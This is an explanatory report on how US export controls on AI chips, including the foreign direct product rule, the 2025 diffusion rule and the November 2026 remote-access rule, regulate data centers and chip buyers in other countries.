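# United States Chip Export Controls as Unilateral Global Regulation of AI

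## What are chip export controls, and how can they regulate AI in other countries?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to transfer them once they are there. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them broadly to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The first target was China, but chips can reach China through other countries, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. The United States therefore soon extended the rules to data centers in countries with which it had no dispute. These countries, which include the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia and Brazil, have signed no treaty on the matter, but they come under American rules because they want American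 chips.

### The chips and who has them

Training an AI model and running it for users both take vast amounts of simple arithmetic. AI chips, or accelerators, do many of these calculations at once, and data centers link thousands of chips together to supply computing power, or "compute". According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 sold for $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

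Governments control chips because other inputs to AI are harder to restrict. Algorithms and know-how spread through papers and conversations, whereas compute is physical and has a narrow supply chain, as Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security*. The Chinese company DeepSeek put this reasoning in doubt when it released its R1 model, which roughly matched an OpenAI model some four months older and used much less compute than comparable Western systems. Egan replies that followers always need less compute, since the amount needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Compute use at the frontier has grown faster than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng,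 said that money had never held the company back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Control over chips therefore gives a government some influence over who works at the frontier and who can serve many users at once, but much less over who eventually obtains abilities that already exist.

American companies dominate the design of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, with Nvidia accounting for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest, and the fifth designer is China's Huawei. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading chips, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that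 etch the finest circuits. Under its foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, so it can regulate a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes for a Malaysian buyer.

Huawei is the main supplier outside this chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

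Most of the chips end up in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI calculated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured by the number of chips, because more of its chips are weak.

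Ownership of AI compute differs from its location, although the figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are in the companies' data centers abroad, and the owners don't always use the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent as belonging to their cloud providers. Its total for China excludes smuggled chips.

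Other countries have little of the world's AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that even China has only three of the 60 largest. A country that wants to build at scale has to import hardware, and nearly all the hardware worth importing falls under American law.

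### The law's basic terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export rules. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

A company that wants to ship such an item must consider what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Any of these factors can make a license necessary. A license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction, often with conditions. BIS guidance warns that the end user or end use may require a license even where the country does not. According to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules, an application for AI chips must state the total computing power of the order and include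 a purchase order, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on it. A license exception waives the requirement for a defined class of shipments, and validated end-user status lets a company that BIS has approved in advance receive chips without individual licenses for as long as it meets set conditions.

US controls continue to apply after a chip is exported. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* includes in its definition of a reexport the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A distributor in Singapore may therefore need US permission to sell servers to a data center in Malaysia. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* also covers a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. This is important for data centers because the use of a chip can change without the chip being moved. An operator that bought hardware to serve local banks and later rents it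 to a Chinese AI company has changed the end use, and may need a license under the November 2026 rule.

The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the license requirement has also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies from these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany needs a license for advanced chips just as its parent does. A data center in a third country that wants to comply therefore has to find out who owns its customers.

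### Counting chips in TPP

The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), and they add it up when they limit a shipment or a data center. The notes to entry 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the doubled figure matches the TOPS or teraflops on their data sheets. Bit length is the precision of the numbers. A chip runs roughly twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length means a designer gains or loses little by quoting a different precision. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. The formula excludes the faster "sparse" rates that manufacturers also advertise, which chips reach by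 skipping zeros in the data.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the calculation at 16 bits comes out the same. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which a data-center chip falls under the strictest paragraph of entry 3A090. (Chips with less power can qualify too if they pack it into a small area.)

By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The B300 is designed to calculate with very short numbers. Its fastest version performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000 (15,000 × 4). Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second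 as an H100, which gives it a TPP of roughly 36,400.

With these values, any limit in TPP can be converted into a number of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, a data center may provide up to 12 million TPP of compute to Chinese and other D:5 customers before the chips supplied to it need a license. An earlier exception for small orders, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, let a single recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year.

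| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Chips in 26.9 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | about 1,700 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 36,400 | about 330 | about 740 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | about 450 |

A fixed TPP limit therefore allows fewer chips with each new generation. Independent researchers often count in "H100-equivalents" instead, which compare chips only by their 8-bit speed. The two units give similar results for a TPUv7 but not for a B300.

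### Denial and conditional access

BIS can use a license requirement either to deny chips to buyers or to set conditions on their access. Denial, which has been the main approach to China, succeeds if the chips never arrive. With conditional access, BIS allows sales to buyers who accept its terms, and the policy succeeds if those buyers change what they do. The two policies conflict because conditions have force only while sales continue, and a buyer who expects a refusal has no reason to keep any promises.

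The Emirati company G42 is an example of conditional access. In 2023 BIS extended its license requirement to countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because it worried that Chinese institutions were using chips there remotely. After months of negotiation over access to Nvidia chips, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, though no Emirati law required it to, and the United States granted licenses (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*). The negotiations took so long that American officials sought standard terms to replace them. In January 2025 they issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to most of them.

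At that point licensing began to look like regulation. In the rule's preamble, BIS described applying export controls "to regulate the global diffusion" of the most advanced AI models and large chip clusters. Any company outside the arms-embargoed countries could, with some limits, apply for approved status. All applicants had to meet published conditions on ownership, staff and computer security, which BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists, so the rule placed duties on foreign firms operating outside the United States.

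Compute Law Blog (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty for breaking the rules at $374,474 per violation, though the underlying statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Losing access to chips may be a greater threat to a foreign operator with few assets in the United States. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions" (quoted by Morrison Foerster).

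The affected governments have no vote on U.S. export controls. The same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. Winter-Levy had warned that other nations might see the diffusion rule as "the coercive imposition of U.S. values".

Export controls differ from ordinary regulation because BIS governs people only through the items they handle, while an ordinary regulator governs everyone within its territory. A Brazilian company that neither buys nor rents controlled chips has no obligations under the controls, and a government can choose Huawei's hardware instead. But Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so that freedom does little to help anyone who wants to build a large data center now. It would help more if Chinese supply grew.

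Export controls also differ in purpose from laws on AI, which usually aim to protect the public from the systems themselves. BIS acts for American national security and foreign policy. Its statement on the November 2026 rule, which uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents said "AI", says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, and it mentions no other danger from AI (BIS, 2026).

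Most of the conditions follow from that aim. They cover who may have compute, how securely it must be kept and which customers it may serve, but hardly address how an AI model should behave. The diffusion rule went a little further. It also controlled the export of model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) and required approved companies to promise not to use their chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

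### Dates, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) places advanced chips bound for China under control.
- November 17, 2023: Wider controls take effect, covering more chips and more countries, as *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports.
- October 2, 2024: Data centers become eligible for validated end-user status, a change that *Export License Exception Expanded* describes.
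- December 2024: BIS extends its reach over foreign-made goods in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 13, 2025: The Biden administration releases the diffusion rule.
- May 2025: The Trump administration says it will not enforce the diffusion rule, and announces AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens case-by-case review of Nvidia H200 sales to China.
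- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still need licenses, as *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains.
- November 19, 2026: A new rule covers remote access through data centers worldwide and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

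## How does US law reach chips that are made and used abroad?

An American rule binds the owner of a chip in Malaysia only if two conditions hold. The chip must be "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over it, and BIS must require a license for the particular shipment or use. BIS's regulation on foreign-made goods, *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, treats these as separate steps, so a chip can be under US jurisdiction everywhere but need a license in only some places. Once a chip is under US jurisdiction, BIS can extend the license requirement to more countries, as it did in November 2026 with Malaysia and four others.

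### The statute

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. According to BIS's December 2024 summary, the act directs the agency to control items that could serve threatening military programs, spread weapons or undermine American foreign policy, which includes promoting human rights and democracy. Those purposes are broad enough to cover many uses of AI. Congress let BIS decide how much American technology brings a foreign product under US jurisdiction, and the agency has changed that threshold repeatedly since 2020.

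ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually requires federal agencies to take public comments before a rule takes effect and lets courts set the rule aside. This is why BIS could publish the November 2026 rule and put it into force on the same day, and why a foreign company has little chance of overturning such a rule in an American court. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Commerce Department also has exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the rules it writes.

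### Jurisdiction over the chip

An item made in the United States, such as a chip from TSMC's plant in Arizona, stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes and however often it changes hands. But most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS needs some other link to the United States to regulate them.

American content is one such link. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is normally 25%, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. BIS gives the calculation:

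US share (%) = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

If a company in Mexico builds a $200,000 server with $40,000 worth of controlled American parts, the American share is 20%, and this rule does not bring the server under US jurisdiction. With $60,000 worth, the share is 30%, and the EAR apply. For some products, any amount of American content is enough. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* lists these products, which include powerful foreign-made computers that contain certain American chips and are bound for particular countries.

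This rule fits AI chips badly. A processor from Taiwan may contain no American parts at all, even though nobody could have designed or made it without American software and machines. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) closes that gap, because it depends on the tools behind a product and not on its contents. For advanced chips it has tests of technology, equipment and destination:

- Technology: the chip is the "direct product" (the immediate result) of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as chip-design software.
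- Equipment: the chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software, or that contains a "major component" of that kind. BIS counts any equipment essential to production as a major component, including testing machines.
- Destination: the chip is going to a place, or to a company, that the rule covers.

A chip falls under the rule if it meets either the technology test or the equipment test and also meets the destination test. The rule sets no minimum percentage of American technology or equipment, so one essential American machine can bring a plant's advanced chips under it, whether the toolmaker built that machine in California or in Malaysia.

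The November 2024 version of § 734.9 covered an advanced chip only if someone knew that it was going to certain groups of countries, or to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This destination test excluded many sales, such as Taiwanese-made chips for a Malaysian bank. The diffusion rule made the test worldwide, and Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept this change while repealing most of the rest of the diffusion rule. Advanced chips made with American tools are now subject to the EAR even if they only go from Taiwan to France. Sales to France normally need no license, but BIS can require one later.

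A buyer can't tell by looking at a chip which machines made it. BIS therefore offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that a product would be subject to the EAR if it went to a covered destination or user. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not accept it as a company's only check.

### When BIS requires a license

A chip that needs no license for its destination may still need one because of its buyer or its use. Anyone supplying specified items to a company or institution on the Entity List needs a license. For some listed organizations, BIS adds a footnote that extends the FDPR to a much wider range of foreign-made goods. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and its affiliates, and footnote 4 covers Chinese organizations in advanced computing. The footnotes apply if the listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user, or if the goods will go into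 something it makes or orders.

A listed company can easily get around the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary under another name. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China (BIS, 2025).

For advanced chips, BIS has a broader test that doesn't depend on naming companies. Since November 2023, it has had a license requirement for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the test covers chips and computers in paragraphs .a and .b of entries 3A090 and 4A090, as well as "related .z" items. The .z paragraphs, which BIS created in 2023, cover products that belong to another entry in the control list, for example because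 they encrypt data, but have the performance of an advanced chip or computer.

The diffusion rule moved the headquarters test to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, companies asked whether the test still applied. BIS did not publish its answer, which was yes, until May 31, 2026. For a year, exporters therefore had reason to be unsure about one of the main limits on Chinese companies abroad. The test also does not cover an independent Malaysian company that buys chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, because the company has no Chinese parent. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

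End-use controls depend on what someone will do with an item. They usually apply when the supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which the EAR define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS may infer such awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A reseller that receives an order for 1,000 servers from a month-old company with no data center cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But a supplier that makes reasonable checks and is deceived may not have broken a rule that requires knowledge.

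That is a serious weakness when a customer hides its purpose well. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a component it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which relies less on what a manufacturer knows. Chipmakers and packaging companies must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-center chips, unless they can show otherwise in one of the specified ways. The November 2026 rule narrows those ways for designers in certain countries.

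### What a foreign company risks

Besides civil penalties, ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations. American prosecutors may have trouble reaching a person who never leaves Malaysia, but a multinational company is easier to reach. Seagate, a hard drive maker with American and Singaporean subsidiaries, kept selling to Huawei after BIS tightened the FDPR in 2020, while its two competitors stopped. BIS held that Seagate's foreign-made drives fell under the equipment test, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million.

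BIS can also cut a company off from American technology. In May 2025, it warned against using certain Huawei chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties, along with prison and fines. In April 2018, BIS barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from receiving American goods for breaking an earlier settlement, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. ZTE regained access after paying a $1 billion penalty and placing another $400 million in escrow.

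A violation also affects companies that had no part in it. Under a general prohibition in the EAR, nobody may knowingly buy, finance, store, use or service an illegally exported item. A data center with smuggled servers may therefore lose its maintenance contractor and bank as well as its supplier.

### How the reach grew, 2020 to 2024

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed licenses, but TSMC could still make Huawei's own designs in Taiwan, because the chips had too little American content to be controlled under the de minimis rule. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign plants made from Huawei's designs using American tools. That August it extended the rule again, to other companies' chips when Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

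Older versions of the FDPR applied to categories of goods and countries. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that the Huawei version targeted a single company, and that BIS then reused the method. BIS issued rules for Russia and Belarus less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine in February 2022. Later that year it applied the method to Chinese organizations in advanced computing.

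Earlier chip controls targeted named companies, but the October 2022 controls applied to China as a whole. They restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, the equipment to make them, and some work by Americans in support of Chinese chipmaking. Two new versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered foreign-made chips for China and foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers. A data center in the Gulf could still buy the same chips freely.

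In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips, which had covered China and Macau, to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to either of two groups of closer partners. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, including Vietnam and several former Soviet republics. D:4 covers missile technology concerns and includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. BIS had not drawn up either list with AI in mind, so whether chip exports to a country needed a license now depended partly on older concerns about missiles. Malaysia and Singapore were on neither list, so exports to them did not need a license. BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries under footnote 4, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported that foundries would need a license to send these companies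 the chips they had ordered.

The data center VEU program of autumn 2024 let approved operators receive chips without a license for each shipment. To apply, an operator had to give details of its customers and security and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) calls the application process "extensive and intensive". BIS had until then mostly decided whether individual orders could go ahead, and the program is an early example of it using chip access to obtain continuing commitments from foreign data centers.

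In December 2024 BIS issued another rule on supplying chipmaking equipment to China. Faegre Drinker (2024) counts two new versions of the FDPR in the rule, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) also lists eight new entries on the control list. BIS exempted equipment shipped from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had already negotiated similar controls with Washington. It did not exempt equipment shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

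Part of the de minimis rule also lets a government free its companies from an American rule by adopting a similar one. Any American content brings some lithography machines under the EAR, unless the exporting country controls the machines itself. Japan began to do so in July 2023, according to a footnote in § 734.4. Malaysia has no such option under the chip rules of November 2026, at least not on published terms.

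### From California to Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian company orders 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 60 million TPP, through a reseller in Singapore.

1. In California, the designer sends its design files to Taiwan. This is an export of technology, and the designer is responsible for it as the exporter. The license requirement for advanced chips also covers the technology behind them, but it does not include Taiwan as a destination.

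2. In Taiwan, the foundry makes the chips with American software and machines, so the FDPR brings them under US jurisdiction. The foundry and the packaging company must check who designed the chips. The presumption that advanced chips are restricted changes nothing here, because nobody disputes that the B300 is a data-center chip.

3. The chips leave Taiwan for Singapore. Since November 19, 2026 this has required a license, which the company that ships them must obtain. If the reseller has already named its Malaysian customer, one license may cover the whole route.

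4. If the reseller instead bought the chips for stock and found the customer later, it makes a separate reexport to Malaysia. The reseller then needs its own license, even if it has no office, staff or property in the United States.

5. In Malaysia, the operator must keep to any conditions on the license. Selling some of the servers to a neighboring company would be an in-country transfer and would require a license too. So would renting 250 of the chips to a Chinese AI company, because they add up to 15 million TPP and the limit is 12 million. The operator carries this duty even if it bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original export.

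The answer depends heavily on who owns the data center and whom it serves:

| Data center in Malaysia | License for the chips in late 2024? | License now? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, local customers | No | Yes |
| US-owned, local customers | No | No, but the supplier must report the sale |
| Chinese-owned | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian- or US-owned, renting over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Generally no | Yes |

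The Malaysian company with local customers faces the greatest change. It has no Chinese owner or users, but it needs a license that an American competitor in Malaysia does not. BIS's stated reason, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, is that Malaysia and the other four countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS attributes this risk to the country, so the company has to apply for a license however good its own record is.

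### The dispute over jurisdiction

States ordinarily claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own nationals. A Singaporean company that ships Taiwanese-made servers to Malaysia is neither American nor acting in America. Critics of US controls argue that the American origin of a product, or of the machines that made it, does not give the United States authority over such a shipment, because goods have no lasting nationality.

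The European Community made this argument in 1982, after the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. That September, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite the ban. The judge found that neither American security nor any direct effect of the sale in the United States justified the ban. Washington lifted the measures in November after talks with its allies.

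The United States has defended its jurisdiction mainly on grounds of security and consent. International law allows a state some authority over foreign conduct that threatens its security. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warns that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The United States also argues that foreign companies consent to its jurisdiction because they choose to buy American technology and know that it comes with conditions.

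Both arguments are stronger for some parts of the rules than for others. The consent argument works fairly well for an operator that applies for VEU status and agrees to inspections, but hardly at all for the owner of secondhand servers who never signed anything with an American supplier. The security argument is persuasive when applied to a Chinese weapons laboratory, but the headquarters test covers every Chinese company, whatever it does. BIS has narrowed the remote-access control slightly by exempting the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat.

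No court is likely to settle the matter. China challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization that December, and the United States replied that national security questions are not for the organization to review. Governments that depend on American chips have been cautious. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported that Singapore asked American officials for details of the November rule and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries". Singapore thereby accepted that American law matters to its companies, without conceding that the United States has a right to regulate them.

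China has copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, or if the makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The first condition works like the de minimis rule and the second like the FDPR. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the plan a "power grab". In November China suspended it for a year, under the same truce that led BIS to suspend its rule on the affiliates of listed companies.

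## How many chips could each country buy under the January 2025 rule?

Most countries, whether as small as Malta or as large as India, could each buy up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips under ordinary licenses over three years. A country could still get many more chips, because small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count toward the limit.

These quantities come from the diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025, 90 FR 4544), which gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that month, so the limits were never tested in practice. They still show how much AI computing power American officials were willing to let friendly countries have.

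### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send data-center AI chips anywhere in the world, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed that requirement for close partners. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 18 that qualified. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

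The White House announced in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to these partners. But the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set conditions. A buyer had to be in the United States or one of the 18 and have its headquarters in that group, so an Indian company's German subsidiary did not qualify. Buyers also had to promise in writing not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission from BIS.

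BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. All remaining countries fell in between, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) puts their number at about 150.

Lawyers and commentators call the groups tier 1, tier 2 and tier 3, with the arms-embargoed countries in tier 3. The provisions that create the groups instead refer to the countries in paragraph (a) of the supplement, to Country Group D:5 and Macau, and to "all other destinations".

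The list of partners divided both the European Union and NATO. Ten EU members were on it, while at least 16 others, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were in the middle group. Cyprus's status is unclear, since Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) counts it among the arms-embargoed countries and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) does not. The middle group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, along with Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

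BIS chose the 18 partly for their own export controls. In a passage that Gibson Dunn quotes, BIS credits their governments with having "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". The law firm concludes that Washington did not believe any of the middle countries had adopted comparable controls on AI chips, which is why Poland and Saudi Arabia were in the same group. But according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule gave middle countries no procedure for joining the 18. Even if Poland had copied every American control, it would have had no defined way to move up, which is a weakness in a policy meant to encourage such controls.

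### The country limit

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the conversion is simple:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Up to that amount, BIS would review license applications under a "presumption of approval", meaning it would grant them unless it found a reason not to. Once licenses had used up the allocation, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". On paper, that is stricter than the "presumption of denial" for China, because a presumption allows some exceptions.

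The 790 million TPP was a total for 2025 through 2027. If BIS licensed the equivalent of 30,000 H100s for Brazil in 2025, Brazil would have 20,000 left for the next two years. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the total. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used. It gave no figures for years after 2027 because it expected security needs and the industry to change.

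All buyers in a country drew on the same allocation. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion recorded just after the rule's release, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND pointed out that if Amazon's cloud business applied first, it would leave less for everyone else. The allocation did not depend on population. It came to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 11 in Malta.

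Fifty thousand H100s would be a lot for most countries, but not for a leading AI company. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who took part in the same discussion, compared the figure with the 44,000 processors in the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to model nuclear weapons. Elon Musk's company xAI had recently built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, twice what a middle country could license in three years.

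The allocation covers fewer chips if they are newer and more powerful. It would cover about 13,200 of Nvidia's B300s. A data center with 100,000 B300s, as many chips as xAI had in its cluster, would have about 6 billion TPP, more than seven times the allocation.

A government could obtain a higher limit by signing an arrangement with the United States. The White House said such arrangements would align the two countries' policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. BIS could then double the country's limit, to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or choose a smaller increase. No country was on the list for an increase when the rule came out.

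### Purchases outside the limit

The exception for small orders let a buyer in any country outside the arms-embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Officials said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller than this, particularly those from universities and hospitals. The exception had several safeguards:

- The annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries.
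- Suppliers had to ship directly to the buyer and could not use distributors.
- They had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

BIS set no limit on how many buyers in one country could use the exception. Ten companies using it in full for three years would receive 807 million TPP between them, slightly more than the country's entire allocation. Chips below the control threshold for performance, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the allocation either, so a country could buy as many as it liked. Goodrich expected governments that disliked the licensing process to buy H20s, which run trained models well but are poor for training them.

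Companies with validated end-user (VEU) status could buy much larger amounts. The diffusion rule split the existing VEU status for data centers into a national and a universal version.

A national VEU could build in one named country, and companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could apply. A company that wanted sites in both Kenya and the UAE needed two authorizations, each with its own allocation. The allocation rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (320,000 H100s) in 2027.

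BIS intended these amounts to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models, according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The schedule fits that aim fairly well, since the allocation would have reached 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, roughly a year after xAI built a cluster of that size.

Covington points out that several national VEUs could operate in one country, each with a full allocation. With three, a country could have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, on top of the 50,000 allowed under its ordinary country limit. A government with capable local companies therefore had much more to gain from getting them approved than from doubling that limit.

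Universal VEU status was only for companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 partner countries. A single authorization covered data centers everywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. BIS set no fixed number of chips for these companies and instead limited how they could spread their computing power:

- They could place at most 25% of it outside the United States and the 18 partners.
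- They could place at most 7% in any single country outside that group.
- American companies had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

The percentages applied to all the advanced AI chips a company owned, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. So a company needed at least three chips in the United States or partner countries for each chip it had in the middle group of countries. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

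| Route | Limit | In H100s | In B300s | Counts toward the country limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
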